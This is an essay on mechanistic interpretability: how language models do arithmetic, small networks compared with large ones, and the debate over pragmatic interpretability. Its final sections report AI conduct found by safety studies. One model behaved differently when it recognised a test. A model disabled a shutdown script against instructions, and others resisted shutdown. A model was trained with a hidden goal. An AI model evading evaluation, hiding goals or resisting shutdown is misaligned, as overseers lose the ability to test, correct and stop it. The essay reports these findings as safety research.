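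In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random weights. It reached only 94.44% accuracy, had no strong short waves, and was often off by one, having learned little more than to estimate the size of the answer. A smaller version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, reached only 53.95% from random weights. When they gave this smaller model GPT-2's pretrained number embeddings, kept those fixed, and trained everything else from random weights, it reached 100% consistently across five random seeds.

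A researcher who trained a network with the same architecture from scratch on this task would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the pretrained model adds. The modular addition network was a better guide, although its task was different. Sums in modular addition wrap around, so training on that task alone produced circles. Sums in ordinary addition up to 520 do not wrap around, and the pretrained model seems to have got its short waves from learning to predict text.

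Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the whole procedure in three larger open models. They tested all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They proposed that the models represent a number a by nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

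A number representation that combines a line with circles is called a helix, because a line and a circle together make a spiral like a spring. For 36, the circle with period 10 gives the last digit (6), the circle with period 2 shows that the number is even, and the line and the circle with period 100 give its size.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests the helix in GPT-J using sums with the wrong first number. It replaces that number's vector with the right number's vector and measures how much the correct answer's logit rises. It then inserts only the part of the vector that the helix describes. For comparison, it also inserts the part along the nine directions in which the vectors vary most, and a fitted polynomial.

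| Task | Whole vector | Helix | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| solve x − a = 0 for x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix keeps about 86% of the effect, more than the nine main directions do. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula does not fit just any data. But the helix does worse than the nine main directions on the last three tasks, which suggests that these tasks use other structure in the number vectors.

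Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last column. Feedforward blocks 14 to 18 turn them into the helix of the sum, and later blocks turn that into scores for the possible answers. Patching 20 of the 448 heads gave about 84% of the effect of patching all of them, and patching 11 of the 28 feedforward blocks gave 95%.

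They call this the Clock algorithm, after the rotation method in modular addition. They could not isolate how the feedforward blocks combine two helices into one, but they suspect the blocks use the same trigonometric identities. This step distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza in small networks, so the evidence supports a shared motif but leaves open whether the mechanism is the same. The helix of the sum also explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and they accept that the Clock may be one method among several.

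The circles also differ between the small networks and language models. The modular addition networks used different frequencies in every training run. Their modulus, 113, is prime, so no frequency is special. In decimal, the last digit repeats every ten numbers, which makes periods of 2, 5 and 10 useful to every language model. A researcher could have predicted these periods from the way people write numbers, but not from the small networks.

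Evidence about larger closed models is much weaker. Zhou and colleagues could not inspect GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or PaLM-2, so they looked at the models' mistakes. Every wrong answer by the two GPT models was off by a multiple of 10, as were 87% of PaLM-2's. This fits a method that handles the last digit separately from the answer's overall size. But it also fits the method children learn in school, because forgetting a carry makes the answer wrong by 10 or 100.

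### Neurons with narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a conclusion that sounds quite different. They studied Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, as well as Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, two of the models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices. Their prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", covered all four basic operations.

They first patched attention heads and feedforward blocks to find a circuit. When they kept the circuit and replaced all other activations with their averages, Llama 3 8B retained, by their measure, 96% of its performance, averaged over the four operations. In the middle and late feedforward blocks, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

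Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of the correct answer, 158, along with the scores of the other numbers in the range. Other neurons respond to one of the two inputs and pass on information for later layers to use. The combined effects of many neurons produce the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither one general algorithm nor a memorised table of answers.

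The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types of rule, which they had drawn up by looking at the neurons. That figure depends on how strict the matching was. They accepted a match if more than 60% of the prompts overlapped, so a neuron could depart noticeably from its rule and still count.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, found similar rules in the attention layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They did not study the model's own heads. They trained a replacement for each attention layer, with about 32,000 very simple heads in place of 32 ordinary ones and at most 128 active at a token, to reproduce the layer's output. For "36 + 62 =", three of these simple heads carry information about the 36 to the last column:

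- one responds to first numbers from 27 to 43
- one responds to last digits 4, 5 and 6
- one responds to last digits 6, 7 and 8

Only 36 fits all three. Another three heads do the same for 62.

In 2025 Anthropic also published a study of its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method links features into circuits, where a feature is a direction in the activations that stands for something people can recognise. ht0324's review of the study, titled *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reports that Claude adds with learned heuristics and features that act like entries in a lookup table. One such feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and makes answers that end in 5 more likely. It is a table entry for SM of 6 and 9. A feature like this determines only the last digit, so other parts of the model have to supply the size of the answer. Anthropic says that its method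 reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

These accounts mostly describe different parts of the models. The helix describes the vectors in the residual stream, while the narrow rules describe neurons and heads that read from those vectors. A neuron that reads from the circle of period 10 receives an input that rises and falls with the last digit. Once the nonlinear function has suppressed the low values, the neuron responds only to two or three neighbouring digits, which would explain rules such as "last digit 6, 7 or 8". A neuron that reads from the line or the circle of period 100 responds to a range of sizes, which would explain rules such as "between 27 and 43".

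Results on individual neurons support this reading. Kantamneni and Tegmark described each important neuron's input in GPT-J as a mix of waves in a, b and a + b. Replacing the real values with these formulas kept about 75% of the performance.

Researchers still disagree about how organised the whole computation is. In the Clock account, the model first builds one representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it, whereas in the heuristics account, many neurons contribute to the answer independently and in no particular order. Evidence from GPT-J fits the Clock account better. Neurons up to block 18 respond mainly to a and b separately, while later ones respond mainly to the sum, which suggests two stages. Patching in the helix of the sum also restored much of the correct answer's score.

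But neurons with narrow rules could also perform the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark failed to isolate, if each neuron responds to a patch of input pairs and adds a small piece of the sum's helix. Nikankin and colleagues treat Fourier features as part of a more complex mechanism, which is compatible with this explanation, but none of these studies tested it.

### Does a language model store the value of an inner expression?

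Adding two numbers does not require the kind of intermediate result that ListOps does. To study such results, researchers need longer expressions, such as 2 + 3 * 3, where a model that evaluates from the inside out would compute 9 first.

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues found that the inner value often ranks highest inside Llama 3.2-3B. Their 8,547 expressions had three operands from 1 to 9 and two operators, with brackets in various places, but the finding covers only about half of them because they left out the ones the model got wrong. They did not identify which column holds the inner value, or replace that value to see if the answer changed, so the study is evidence that the value often appears, but not that the model uses it.

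Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also tested whether the model represents which operator to apply first. A probe on the operators' vectors after the first attention layer got every test case right. This is puzzling because the * is applied first in 2*3+4 and second in 2*(3+4), but a left-to-right model receives the same tokens up to and including the * in both, so its vector there should be the same. Perhaps the tokenizer joined the * to the bracket after it, or the test left out one of these forms. Either way, the probe may have detected brackets and operator types rather than an order the model had computed.

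The correct answer to 3 + 4 * 5 is 23, but working from left to right gives 35. The researchers exchanged entries between the model's vectors for + and *, one at a time, and ranked the entries by how much each exchange raised the score of 35. Exchanging enough of the top-ranked entries together made the model answer 35 in several cases. Because they chose the entries for this effect, the result shows that such entries exist but is weaker evidence that the model normally uses them to represent precedence.

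Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested more directly where the model does the work. Their main example was A + B + C in Llama 3 8B, which got 99.4% of these sums right when it had to answer at once. A left-to-right model could compute A + B at the column of B, store it there, and add C later. They restricted the model in three stages to see if it needs to do this:

1. For the first 15 of 32 layers, no column could use the other numbers in the prompt. They replaced each column's vector with its average over many prompts that had the same token in that position and other numbers elsewhere. The vector still carried general information, such as that this is an addition problem, but nothing about the other numbers.
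2. For the next two layers, only the last column could read from the other columns.
3. For the remaining layers, even the last column could read only from itself and from the marker at the start of the text.

The restricted model still gave the right answer on 99.5% of the sums that the full model solved. Its column for B never receives A, so that column cannot hold A + B, and all the adding has to happen in the last column, after layer 16. Three attention heads collect the numbers, one each for A, B and C. Removing the 59 least important of the 64 heads in the two transfer layers left accuracy at 95.5%.

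This shows that the model does not need a partial sum in an earlier column, but the last column may still hold one. The feedforward blocks after layer 16 could add A and B before adding C, or combine all three at once. The intact model might also store partial sums elsewhere without depending on them. Cutting the last column's access to the other columns in layer 15 alone sharply reduced performance on every task, so the full model does rely on the same transfer.

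The result is also weaker evidence about how models process trees than it might seem. A + B + C is a flat sum, like an SM inside an SM in ListOps, so its effective depth is 1. The same is true of A + B − C, since subtraction only changes a sign. A model doesn't need an inner value for either expression. For 2 + 3 * 3, it needs the product, or something equivalent, before it can add. Researchers could learn more about ListOps by applying Mamidanna and colleagues' method to expressions like this.

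In both small and large models, attention gathers the operands and feedforward blocks combine them. The path network that Brinkmann and colleagues studied also climbed mostly in the last column. But the small networks also stored results in other columns, which Llama 3 does not need to do on sums. The heads that He and colleagues studied for "36 + 62 =" deliver operands to the last column in the same way, but these arithmetic prompts have only two operands, so they provide no evidence about inner values.

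Even closely related models can differ. Llama 3 8B got only 29.6% of A − B + C problems right, and the restricted version reproduced 31% of those correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B got 97.7% right, and the restricted version reproduced 97% of them. When addition problems were written as word problems about cookies or as lines of Python, the restricted model scored only 0.5% and 0.1%, while the full model got over 99% of both right. A model may therefore use a different mechanism for "A + B =" than for the same sum in another form.

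None of these expressions nests more than two operations, so the studies cannot show how a language model would handle a ListOps expression five levels deep. They also only cover models that answer without writing out intermediate steps. If a model first writes "3 * 3 = 9", the inner value is in the text and the model only has to add 2 and 9. The work on helices and heuristics may then apply to each step, even if the model could not evaluate the whole expression at once. Researchers would still need to check that the later steps depend on the written value, for example by changing the 9 to an 8 and seeing whether the answer falls by one.

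### The same task in GPT-2 small and in two attention heads

Indirect object identification, the task of naming who receives something in a sentence (for example, that Ana and not Tom gets the bill), allows a direct comparison. Wang and colleagues first worked out how GPT-2 small, a model trained on ordinary text, performs this task. They found a circuit of several kinds of attention head, in which later heads use the output of earlier ones.

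Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny networks on only the bare task. Each input has two names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker after which the network must give the other name. Six possible names make 60 possible sequences. The networks have vectors of only eight entries and no feedforward blocks.

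With one layer and one head, the network narrowed the answer down to the two names in the input but could not choose between them. With two heads, it got every sequence right. The first head attends about equally to the first two names and adds roughly

correct name + wrong name

to the last column. The second head attends to the repeated name and to the one that was not repeated, and adds roughly

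correct name − wrong name

The wrong name cancels out, leaving the correct one. The match is approximate because the second head's output also has a component along the sum.

Unlike in GPT-2 small's circuit, both heads in the tiny network work in the same layer and add their results, so neither depends on the other. Adhikari also trained a network with two layers of one head each, which does pass information between layers. When he subtracted the first layer's output from what the second layer uses to form its queries, accuracy fell by about 100%. Doing the same for the values lowered accuracy by about 93%, and for the keys by 27%. So even on the bare task, the architecture determines whether the heads work side by side or in sequence.

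Adhikari suggests that GPT-2's circuit is more complicated because the model has to handle many tasks at once. That is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and feedforward blocks, and its inputs are real sentences in which names appear in varying places. In the tiny networks' inputs, the names are always in the same places, and accuracy fell to about 70% without position information. Every training batch also contained all 60 sequences, so the tiny networks' perfect score does not measure performance on new inputs. Training a 12-layer network on the bare task, or a tiny one on varied sentences, would help separate these explanations. The two circuits share the task and, loosely, the idea of cancelling the repeated name.

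### Why a shared model may solve the problem differently

Training can shape every part of a small model for a single task, whereas a language model uses the same number embeddings for prices, dates and page numbers as for sums. The helix in GPT-J matters for subtraction and for telling odd from even as well as for addition, so addition uses a representation that other tasks may have helped to create. The strongest evidence for this comes from Zhou and colleagues, who transferred the embeddings from a pretrained model into a fresh network and kept them fixed. This change alone raised accuracy from 54% to 100%.

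Attention heads and neurons are also shared between tasks. About 55% of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found important for one arithmetic operation were also important for at least one other. Heads described by He and colleagues turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", and handle acronyms, copying and comparisons of size as well. These researchers estimate that about a quarter of the attention functions they separated were spread over several of the original heads. Because one head can do several jobs and several heads can share one, researchers should not expect to find the path network's layout of one head per step.

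Sharing may also affect where a model computes. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that Llama does its arithmetic in the last column because language models learn to predict the next token at every position. In A + B + C, the column at B is trained to predict the token that follows B, and little in training rewards storing a partial sum there for later. The researchers did not test this hypothesis. Training for the ListOps networks, by contrast, usually rewards only the final answer, so the earlier columns can hold anything that helps.

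The way a language model splits text into tokens also constrains how it can process numbers. GPT-J, Pythia and Llama treat a short number such as 62 as a single token, so all these studies could look for one vector per number. Gemma and Qwen split numbers into digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that such models need an additional procedure to put the digits together, so they cannot use exactly the method found in GPT-J. These models' inputs are closer to those of ListOps, where every digit is its own token.

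## When is it better to study the large model directly?

As Zhou and colleagues found with GPT-2-XL, a network trained from scratch on sums can be a poor guide to how a pretrained model adds. It is tempting to infer that anyone interested in language models should skip small networks altogether. But large models are harder to study in several ways:

| | Small model on an algorithmic task | Large language model |
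|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the right answer | The generator supplies the answer and every intermediate value | Available for tasks such as arithmetic, rarely for anything else |
| Cost of an experiment | Low enough to train and compare 100 networks, as Wu and colleagues did | Retraining is usually unaffordable, and outsiders often can't see the weights |
| Completeness of explanation | Nearly complete for a few networks, though ARC is stuck at 432 parameters | Partial, usually a few components for one behaviour |
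| Presence of the behaviour of interest | Only what the task calls for | Whatever the model does, including things nobody planned |
| Risk of building methods that work only on easy cases | High | Lower, though a method can still fit the quirks of one model or test |

A generator can also write prompts for a language model, so the difference in the first row is smaller than it looks. *MIB* did this with two-digit sums, where the researchers knew every carry. But most of what people want to know about language models involves tasks that don't come from a generator. For example, when a model ranks one job applicant above another, there is no list of correct intermediate judgements to use as labels for training a probe.

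Large models also make it hard to find out why a mechanism formed. Nanda and colleagues could explain grokking because they retrained their network with different starting weights, more data and less weight decay. A researcher who finds a helix in GPT-J cannot easily retrain the model to see whether the helix forms again.

Some questions don't arise in a small model. Every ListOps expression has exactly one reading, so the task gives no information about how a model handles ambiguous sentences such as "the chicken is ready to eat". The task also involves no world knowledge, since the digits don't refer to anything. Intentions are the clearest gap, because a ListOps network that answers 5 instead of 7 has made an error, and it makes no sense to ask whether it lied.

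### Casper's criticism of toy problems

Stephen Casper, who sees interpretability mainly as a way to find and fix faults in AI systems, has argued that the field relies too much on toy problems and has achieved little by doing so. *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (Casper, 2023) divides the work into forming a hypothesis about what a network does and then testing it. Casper thinks testing may be fairly tractable, thanks to methods like causal scrubbing. Forming the hypothesis is hard because it amounts to writing a program that matches the network. Computer scientists have long tried to automate writing programs from examples of their behaviour, but their methods still fail on large problems.

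Anyone who understands ListOps can write down the stack procedure in a few minutes, so researchers can form a hypothesis about how a model solves it by hand. Success on such a toy task gives them practice at testing hypotheses but is little evidence of whether they could come up with the right one for a behaviour that no one knows how to program. Casper concluded that interpretability would become practically useful only if researchers automated hypothesis generation.

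Casper's objection only partly applies to the networks in earlier sections, because researchers had to discover the hypothesis even on these toy tasks. Nanda knew how to add modulo 113 but did not know from this that the network would use angles, and few programmers would have guessed that the 2-SAT network tries every assignment. But researchers found these algorithms by inspecting networks with one or two layers, and ARC's difficulties with a 432-parameter network suggest that such inspection stops working while networks are still very small. Those difficulties support Casper's worry about scale more strongly than his own examples do.

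One commenter objected that solving toy problems has often led to theories that help with real ones, and that understanding small mechanisms deeply can be useful in unpredictable ways. Casper found this plausible but vague. He replied that toy work should eventually produce tools that compete with other engineering methods, and that he saw no clear trend in that direction after about six years of research on circuits. However, he told AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, that he would never argue that basic discoveries about networks are useless, only that he emphasises them less.

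### Judging research by what it does on real models

Nanda has moved in the same direction. In 2025 he told the podcast host Wiblin that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. Later that year his team at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up on complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and now measures progress with proxy tasks. These are objective tests on current models that stand in for problems researchers expect to face with future ones.

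The main reason was the team's experience. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, hoping that each entry would have a recognisable meaning. The team improved on the usual measure of progress, how closely the re-expressed activations matched the originals, without learning whether the method was useful. It learned more from concrete tests. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on these dictionaries would cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but they mostly did not.

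A good example comes from Anthropic's checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite years of work on them.

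Subtracting the direction may have caused the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal, because the direction might also contain ideas related to misbehaviour. Google DeepMind raises this possibility but doubts that it happened here. Either way, a ListOps network could not have exposed the problem, because it cannot tell a test from ordinary use.

The team also has reasons to doubt that complete explanations of large models are achievable. In self-repair, other components make up for part of the loss when a researcher removes one, so the experiment understates what the removed component normally does. The attention layers and feedforward blocks of GPT-2-XL seemed to do this when computing remainders. Recent models also write long chains of reasoning and use tools, which makes the computation behind one answer far longer than a single pass through the layers.

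Google DeepMind advises researchers who want to explore freely to start in settings that resemble future systems. This excludes toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 small, and models deliberately trained to misbehave, because research on them can too easily end up explaining quirks that don't generalise. Google DeepMind still thinks projects on such models can be very good, but they need a more convincing argument for why the result will matter.

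Yet the team approves of one proxy task that uses a deliberately altered model. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. The exercise has a known answer, which is the main advantage of ListOps, but uses a much larger model. It was easier than the real problem would be, because the researchers received a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some of their solutions amounted to a clever document search.

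### Replies to the pragmatic vision

The article's first commenter, whom others call Richard, objected to choosing research by its expected use. He argued that the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to justify this way in advance, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before inventing them. Google DeepMind had partly conceded the point. Its members disagree about how much basic science the field needs, and they want some researchers to keep doing it, but they believe curiosity already draws too many people to it. Another commenter replied to Richard that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

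A second objection is that even if the pragmatic approach worked, it might only make existing safety work somewhat more effective. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* points out that a full understanding, by contrast, might produce guarantees, for instance that a model honestly reports its beliefs.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) criticises judging interpretability by a chosen downstream measure. Google DeepMind acknowledges a version of this problem. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would score very well on a test made of such cases and miss strategic deception entirely. The team proposes to keep checking whether the test still tracks the goal, which only works if someone notices when it doesn't.

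Four days after the pragmatic article, Gao (2025) directly defended complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead, whereas a proper debugger often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future systems to look very different from current ones, so researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when a new system breaks it.

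He also answers the complaint about feedback: researchers can replace a network's activations with the ones their explanation predicts and measure how much performance drops. He says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of this test, which leaves a lot of room for measurable progress.

Gao argues for starting small because each explained model should help with the next. If researchers had a fully interpretable network as capable as OpenAI's GPT-1, they would learn a lot about how to build an interpretable GPT-2. One commenter wanted to start even smaller, with one-layer models, and fully understand those before trying two layers and then four. ARC similarly thinks that ambitious researchers have put too little effort into fully explaining slightly complex models.

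Another commenter called full understanding unattainable because a large model contains more detail than any person can hold in mind. Asking one question at a time does not remove the difficulty, because being certain of the answer would still require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes it. The commenter saw little difference between settling for a reasonably good argument and taking the pragmatic approach.

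Another argument for Gao's position is that when developers use a signal from inside a model to decide how to train it, the training rewards hiding that signal. A deeper understanding of the model might be harder to evade and would help developers correct the underlying cause. This is a serious reason to pursue that understanding, but it assumes that developers will reach it in time.

The two sides seem to differ mainly on that assumption. Google DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years and especially values results within two to five, since it considers very capable AI possible by then. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the potential benefits justify the risk. ARC's results on AlgZoo suggest that working up from tiny networks takes a long time. That is reasonable for someone who expects decades of further research, but not for someone who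 expects to need answers about a particular model in three years, unless automation speeds up the work enormously.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes to get this speed by training AI systems to interpret models. In its example, one part of an AI assistant compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a second part answers questions about the model's behaviour using only that list. More data and computing power should make the assistant better, and people can inspect the list. But an assistant that predicts behaviour well could still describe the mechanism wrongly, as the simple account of the 2-SAT network did. Networks with a known mechanism, which researchers already use to test circuit-finding tools, would be well suited to checking for this error.

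### Three settings between ListOps and a deployed model

Researchers do not have to choose between the two extremes. Ziming Liu (2026), in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, separates the complexity of the network from the complexity of the data, since an AI researcher can change each independently. This grid follows his numbering, with examples added from this subject:

| | Simple network | Complex network |
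|---|---|---|
| Simple data | Zone 1: small models on ListOps or modular addition | Zone 2: standard language model designs trained on controlled synthetic data |
| Complex data | Zone 3: small networks trained on ordinary text | Zone 4: deployed language models |

Liu calls everything outside Zone 4 a toy model.

**Controlled data, standard network.** Liu places the *Physics of Language Models* series in Zone 2. In its first part, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2023) trained GPT-style models on strings from artificial grammars. The strings could be hundreds of tokens long and had no brackets to mark their structure, so a short stretch did not show how its parts fitted together. The models learned to generate valid strings, and their internal activations contained the structure of the parse tree. Their attention patterns resembled the standard method for parsing such strings, which combines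 results for short stretches into results for longer ones.

Studying models trained on strings generated from a grammar is a useful step beyond ListOps, where brackets mark the tree explicitly. The correct parses are still known, because the grammar determines them. But the results don't show that a model trained on English parses sentences the same way, since English has no complete grammar to check against and a model can often use meaning instead.

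Elhage and colleagues trained Transformers with one or two layers and no feedforward blocks on ordinary text. In the two-layer networks they found induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "Ana Silva" appears early in a text and "Ana" appears again, an induction head finds the token that followed the first "Ana" and makes "Silva" more likely. This takes two layers because a head in the first layer must mark each token with the one before it.

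Researchers later found similar heads in much larger models. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, also credits the discovery of these heads with leading to better state space models, the kind of network that S4 belongs to. This is the kind of engineering benefit Casper asked for. An algorithmic task would probably not have revealed this mechanism unless its designer had already thought to include repeated sequences.

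In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained Transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had few connections to trace. They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they cut the model down to the smallest part, or circuit, that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary Transformer that predicted code equally well.

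The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Interpreting a circuit like this took about a day.

The circuit for nested lists estimates depth by averaging over opening brackets, and this explanation led to two correct predictions. The first was that the failure on very long lists would also appear in ordinary Transformers of similar ability. The second was that unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list could make the sparse model close the list with two brackets. The first prediction is especially valuable because the explanation came from one model and held in another.

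Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce or fully explain the most capable models. They have therefore begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned maps between their activations. In one test, they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and mapped the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The circuits also explain only narrow choices between two tokens, and even the nested-list circuit would probably be hard to find without examples of the task.

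A common complaint about toy models is that a result may fail in a real model, or hold there for a different reason. Liu advises moving between the small and large models one change at a time. If a researcher understands the small model and the large one behaves differently, finding the step where the behavior changes shows what the difference depends on.

One of Liu's students was studying a strange effect in an image-generating model trained on a standard set of small photographs. A tiny network trained on points in a plane showed the same effect, but the student could not tell whether the cause was the same. Liu suggested keeping the large network and reducing the training set to ten photographs, one for each category. Zhou and colleagues did something similar when they moved GPT-2's number embeddings into a new network.

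### Choosing a setting for two questions

A small model trained on ListOps is the place to start for a researcher who wants to know whether Transformers can learn to evaluate nested lists from the inside out, and whether the procedure works at depths they have never seen. The researcher can control the effective depth of the training expressions, train ten copies of the model, patch in the value of an inner list whose correct result is known, and test the networks on deeper expressions. A large language model would be a poor choice because its training data may have included nested code of any depth, so no one could tell which depths were new to it.

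A researcher who wants to know how Llama evaluates nested expressions should study Llama itself, because a network trained only on ListOps may build different representations. The ListOps generator can still supply prompts, corrupted versions of them and intermediate values. Small models could also suggest hypotheses to test in Llama, such as whether the result of an inner expression appears at its closing bracket.

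To find out whether a deployed model deceives its users, researchers have to study that model. Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows a good way to begin. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that the machine would shut down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that the model seemed confused by two instructions it could not both follow, although its behaviour had looked like self-preservation. When they added an instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

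The researchers did not need to look at any activations. In later tests by Palisade, a research group, some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not cover every model. Written reasoning is a sensible first source of hypotheses about deception, but a model that intends to deceive might leave out the relevant part. If changing the prompt cannot distinguish an honest mistake from a lie, researchers have a reason to study the model's internals, using probes or the kind of steering used on Sonnet 4.5.

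The researcher still doesn't know the model's true intentions and needs another way to test the probe. One option is to train a copy of the model to lie about a specific subject and check whether the probe detects the lies. If it misses them, its failure to find deception in the deployed model is only weak evidence that the model is honest. Detecting them would show that the probe can find deception of that kind, but deception that arose without being deliberately trained may look different inside the model.
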